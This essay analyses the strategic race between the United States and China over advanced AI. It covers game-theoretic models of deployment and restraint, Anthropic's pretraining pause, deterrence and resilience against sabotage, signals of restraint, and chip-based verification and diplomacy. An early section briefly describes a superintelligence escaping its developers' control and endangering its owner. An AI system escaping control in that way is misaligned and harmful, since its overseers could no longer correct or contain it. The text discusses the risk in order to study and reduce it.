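Deploying today is better if the rival will also deploy today, as Tan argues, but waiting is much better if the rival will wait. A player should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 84% likely to deploy today. If D were 1,000, that threshold would be 98%, so a worse catastrophe does encourage restraint. The only exception is when D is below 8, where deploying today is better whatever the rival does.

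Tan's conclusion therefore fits the last stage of a race, when each side is almost certain that the other is about to deploy. A leader whose rivals are clearly more than a year behind can safely wait. As its lead shrinks, it becomes less sure that they are that far behind and has more reason to hurry.

Waiting would only partly solve the problem. If the two players in the example could keep delaying deployment, they would wait two years, until the risk had fallen to 12.5%, and then both deploy. Each player's expected payoff would be −4.25, which is far better than −45.5 but still worse than never deploying.

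### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The table above shows a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than 89% likely to race.

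Katzke and Futerman start from the belief of advocates of racing that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. An AI that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. It could gain such an advantage only by improving too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. A race makes this worse by shifting resources from control to capabilities. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival might attack the project and that the few people in charge of it might seize power at home.

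Their own example shows how a government could accept all this and still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will then go ahead, unless it has good reason to think that its restraint would bring the chance of China building one below 10%.

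In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each kind of dilemma applies. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

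If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of finishing first and B the value of finishing second. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is more than the shared cost c, and a problem of trust if it is less. For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, accelerating is worth 24, so a shared cost above 24 would make mutual restraint stable.

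The shared harm does not cancel out here, because the two countries can avoid it if both hold back. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing. Both results can be right, and the disagreement is about whether the United States and China each already assume the other will rush.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. If the chance of AGI arriving in a round rises from 10% to 50%, the final prize counts nine times as much relative to those returns. Countries that benefit from restraint while AGI seems distant may therefore abandon it as AGI gets closer. Restraint also depends on a careful country earning higher ordinary returns than one that accelerates alone, which is doubtful while companies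 make money by releasing better models first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also from RAND, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In Root's basic model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. In both RAND models, a large enough shared danger can encourage restraint, contrary to Tan.

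Many people inside the companies seem to want relief from the pressure to race. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. Players in either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a binding agreement, so the statement doesn't show which one developers are in. Reassurance might be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone would have to enforce the agreement.

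### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues for speed because of a different danger, that governments will misjudge one another before AGI arrives. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty that faster development could shorten. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from crisis to crisis with little idea of each other's intentions. She also hopes AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival would react to their decisions.

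Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, hurrying would save little time and would mostly cut into testing. He worries about armed forces as well as companies. Once they fear that delay will put them at a disadvantage, they may hand more decisions to AI, which he thinks would make crises likely.

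Kreps's case also depends on her assumption that governments can see roughly how large their rivals' training runs are and how well those rivals' models perform. But a race gives each side reasons to hide this information, and she concedes that a state that is open when its rivals are not could put itself at a disadvantage.

Openness can also make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. Tan expects reliable monitoring to let a leader slow down while its rivals are clearly far behind, but a lagging state that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. Still, most of the pre-AGI benefits Kreps describes would come from openness, which governments can pursue without speeding up.

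### Spending a lead on caution

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and to make the model more reliably behave as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

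Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He thinks this works best if Anthropic leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race as well as to be careful.

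The delay barely postpones dangerous AI, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the postponement is two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a much stricter measure, a cap on the share of computing power that companies can spend on making AI more capable.

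| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

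These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they may share mistakes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Two or three days understates what the pretraining delay might achieve, since six weeks of security work could prevent a theft. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

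A leader that slows down may see its lead shrink by less than the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This helps Anthropic less when it slows down alone, because OpenAI builds its own models and could use the six weeks to get ahead.

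## What could reduce the pressure to act early?

A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November, mostly gives its competitors time to catch up. Governments can do more, because they can change what a rival expects from an attack. In the earlier calculation, attacking an AI programme was worthwhile when

qsL > C.

The programme's owner can lower s, the attack's chance of success, by protecting the programme. It can raise C, the attacker's losses from attacking, by threatening to retaliate. It can lower q and L, the rival's chance of being dominated and the harm it would suffer if it were, by giving the rival less to fear from waiting. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calls these strategies "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

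### Making attacks fail

Protection can mean shooting down missiles, hiding data centres, keeping hackers out, or having enough spare capacity to carry on after an attack. Mueller points out that a country pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. The attacker can also choose the weakest point, so protecting nine tenths of an industry may achieve little.

In the earlier example, the attacker gave up 1 to attempt covert sabotage, which had a 5% chance of preventing a harm of 100. A government that thought its rival had an even chance of dominating it would expect the sabotage to prevent 2.5 in harm, more than the 1 it gave up, so it would go ahead. To make the sabotage not worth attempting, the defender would have to reduce the sabotage's chance of success below 2%.

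Mueller uses "preempt" to mean destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. This would be another early strike, and he warns that it could set off a major war between the United States and China.

Resilience is a safer option. It is central to Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which borrows from the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-improving military AI. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, not to win the race or slow it down. Good countermeasures would also give the United States less reason to strike first, because they would reduce the harm that a rival's lead could do to it.

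The amount of resilience needed depends on the frontier gap. A follower that is four months behind can draw level only if its attack delays the leader by at least four months. If the United States lost half its chips, better algorithms would take about five months to make up for the loss. If it spread its chips so widely that an attack could destroy only 30% of them, making up for the loss would take less than two and a half months, and the follower would have risked a war and still be behind. As before, these times are probably too short, but spreading the chips out would still help. It would be difficult to get companies to pay for this, and Mueller expects them to resist such inefficiencies unless someone convinces them of the need.

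Resilience mainly protects a lead in compute. Backup copies also protect an unreleased model from destruction, though each copy is another that a spy could steal. Quick patching is the nearest equivalent for defending against exploits.

### Making attacks costly

Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. If the victim has a chance a of identifying the attacker and retaliating, and the retaliation does harm R, the attacker's expected loss rises from C to C + aR. For the saboteur with an expected gain of 2.5 and C = 1, the threat works only if aR is more than 1.5.

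| Chance of identifying and punishing the attacker | Retaliation needed to deter the sabotage |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30 |
| 10% | 15 |
| 50% | 3 |

On this scale, being dominated by a rival is a harm of 100. A victim that can rarely identify its attackers would have to threaten retaliation nearly a third as bad as that, and few people would believe such a threat in response to a spoiled training run. A country that gets better at tracing attacks can make milder threats, which a rival will take more seriously. Mueller considers better tracing plainly desirable because it also poses no threat to anyone who has not attacked.

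Other ways to make a threat believable have drawbacks. A government can announce exactly what would trigger retaliation, but its rival may then feel safe doing anything short of that. It can also put data centres near cities, where an attack would be more likely to escalate, but Delaney advises putting them in remote places.

The threat of retaliation protects compute best, because it is hard to blow up a data centre anonymously. It does little to protect weights and methods, because a skilled thief can steal them without leaving a trace.

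### Making it safer to wait

Threats may also fail against a government that thinks waiting would be worse than war, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. To hold back, such a government needs reason to believe it can survive losing the race.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could provide one. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made doing so easy. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

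They see two main obstacles. The first is that power may change, so a penalty that would deter the United States today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The second is that intentions may change, because new leaders take office and people may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. A rival could therefore believe that an American promise was sincere and still doubt that it would last.

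Patell and Guest then consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the United States would pay.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Example | Can it show restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if the promise is broken | A public pledge that puts a reputation at risk | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens later | Building a base to show commitment to an ally | No |
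| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens | Running that base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

An example with invented numbers shows why sunk costs fail to signal restraint. Suppose a rival will attack unless it sees a convincing signal, and the war would cost the United States 30. Domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 30 for a signal that prevented the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 130, because it would both avoid the war and go on to dominate its rival. Making the signal more expensive would therefore deter the restrained government first.

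A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is more than 100, even an aggressive government gains nothing by breaking its word, so the rival doesn't need to know whether the government it faces is aggressive. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

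Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could back a promise with a deposit by keeping a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise, so the penalty wouldn't depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its own rival at the same time. It is unclear how many chips would be enough, and Patell and Guest admit that such arrangements are far outside normal policy.

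The most complete reassurance would be to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers might build AI that could not design certain weapons, or that refused to. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. The rival would also need to be sure that there was no secret system without these limits, that ordinary research would not produce the same weapons, and that today's AI would not help build a less restrained successor.

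Some weaker measures are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike. Patell and Guest do not expect any of these measures to be enough alone, but think several together might be.

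### Why doubt helps

The promise does not have to be perfect if the rival is unsure that it is in danger. The United States would dominate the rival only if AI can provide that much power and the United States both gets it and chooses to use it. Suppose the rival would attack if it put the chance of all three above 10%. If it were certain of the first two, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of the third was below 10%. If it gave each of the first two a 50% chance, the United States would only have to convince it that the chance of the third was below 40%, which a set of modest measures might achieve.

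The United States can also promise restraint more easily if its rival expects the American lead to be temporary. The promise then has to last only until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself. The frontier gap is a few months, so a promise that held for two or three years might be enough. However, a leader that expects to lose its advantage has more reason to use it quickly, so the promise would have to be strongest during those years.

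Restraint is most useful when a country's lead in models might become permanent. It is much less useful for a single exploit or a modest lead in chips, because neither threatens another country's survival.

### Restraint combined with resilience

Mazarr proposes a strategy that does not rely so heavily on promises. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and might work together against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
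- Each would gather as much intelligence as possible on the other's AI. Mazarr expects this to become more important than intelligence on the other's armed forces.
- The United States would keep investing in AI, so that it never fell far enough behind to consider desperate measures.
- Both would become harder to hurt, by dispersing and defending their AI industries and by preparing power grids, hospitals and the public for attacks and accidents involving AI.

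The promise not to attack is the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for the promise to work alone, and gives the most weight to resilience. He wants each side to be sure it could absorb an attack and retaliate, as the nuclear powers could in the Cold War.

This seems more robust than restraint alone, because a country that can survive the other breaking its promise depends less on that promise being kept. The investment is probably the weakest part, because both countries can avoid falling behind only if they can tell that they are level, which is difficult if they measure AI differently.

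Mueller adds that no country can make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and also leave it vulnerable in order to reassure a rival. Resilience avoids most of this conflict because measures such as keeping spare chips, though they cost money, don't help a country invade another.

### Could a country prove what its chips are doing?

A promise is more credible if the other side can check it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how AI chips themselves could make this possible. A small security processor, sealed in with the AI chip, would record how the owner used the chip and could prove specific facts about that use to outsiders. It could also block forbidden work. For example, a company could commit to keeping its chips out of any training run above a certain size for the next year. The hardware would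 enforce that promise, which would ease the commitment problem.

Both countries would first have to trust the device. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards on purpose, so China would have reason to worry about hidden flaws in an American design. One solution is to use two security processors, one from each side, and have the chip lock itself if their results differ.

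Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody tampered with the chips in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 rigged chips into production, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If 5,000 chips were rigged, random testing would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a cheat would have little chance of hiding that many. But a single rigged chip might be enough to smuggle out a model's weights, and the test would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. Random testing is therefore much better at policing large amounts of compute than at protecting weights.

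Governments would also have to register older chips that lack the device, because there are more than enough of them to train an advanced model in secret. If every new chip had the device and the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips without it would make up only 9% of the total after two years, but there would still be about as many of them as today. Patell and Guest also cite an estimate that the technology may need several more years of development.

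The two countries would still have to agree on what to promise. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop either from getting too far ahead, by limiting the size of training runs, requiring both to share their best models, or letting each switch off some of the other's chips. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead as long as it did not build anything that threatened its rival's nuclear deterrent. The leader would presumably prefer this. Aarne and Petrie think the follower might refuse it, because if an unforeseen kind of weapon appeared, the follower would already be too far behind to do much about it.

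### Is AI too ordinary for arms control?

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same model can manage deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell which use it served, and would then learn commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear inspections avoid this problem because a foreign government learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft by visiting its power stations.

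They would rather make military uses of AI easy to recognise. Governments could require AI weapons to run on separate hardware and isolated networks, or to carry technical markers that civilian systems lack. Rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

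Vaynman and Volpe expect a "cartel" of leading countries and companies to set such standards, rather than a global treaty. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. The standards could make AI-guided missiles and drones less alarming. They would help less with a secret model that is good at hacking, because attackers and defenders use similar tools.

Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful, because their devices could prove one fact without revealing everything else. Whether this gets around the dead zone probably depends on which fact has to be proved. Governments can count chips without knowing what they do, and a limit on the total would require only good tracking of production and sales. Proving the size of a training run is harder. Proving that AI has no military purpose may be close to impossible, and Aarne and Petrie admit that a chip controlling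 a drone could hardly detect whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs.

Openness can also increase the danger. A register of where all the chips are gives an attacker a list of targets. A follower that can watch the leader's training runs may discover that its last chance to interfere is approaching. Patell and Guest warn that even new rules for secret AI weapons could lead others to think such weapons are coming. Governments could reduce the risk by exchanging chip totals instead of locations, though totals are harder to check.

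### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu finds that they meant different things by it (*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*).

They put more in writing in September, when Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which largely match. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, planned another exchange by the end of November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS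 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese statement uses "AI".

The channel was still only a concept in late September, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The two sides had not settled who would decide what counts as a serious threat. The commentary connects the channel to a CNN report about a near miss in spring 2026, in which a chatbot used by American analysts wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was taking nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already airborne when a senior analyst spotted the mistake and the military called off a planned boarding of the ship. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel, so the connection rests only on timing.

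A channel between governments could be most useful when an intrusion into an important network is ambiguous. A government that found a foreign AI agent in its military systems could ask whether it was there by accident. It might not believe the answer, which is a good reason for the regular conversations that *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends holding before an emergency. Patell and Guest also see diplomatic assurances as weak evidence, but think repeating them helps show that intentions have not changed.

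The November talks in Shenzhen produced less in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Xi also called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI should always remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a television interview the next day, claiming the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account does not mention such an agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

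If both armed forces followed such a rule, leaders would have more time to think in a crisis. But neither side could easily check whether the other was following it, and the rule would not affect how fast anyone's lead fades. A limit on computing power might affect that, and chips are the easiest of these assets to count. Huxiu's commentary notes that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept export controls on chips off the agenda in September.
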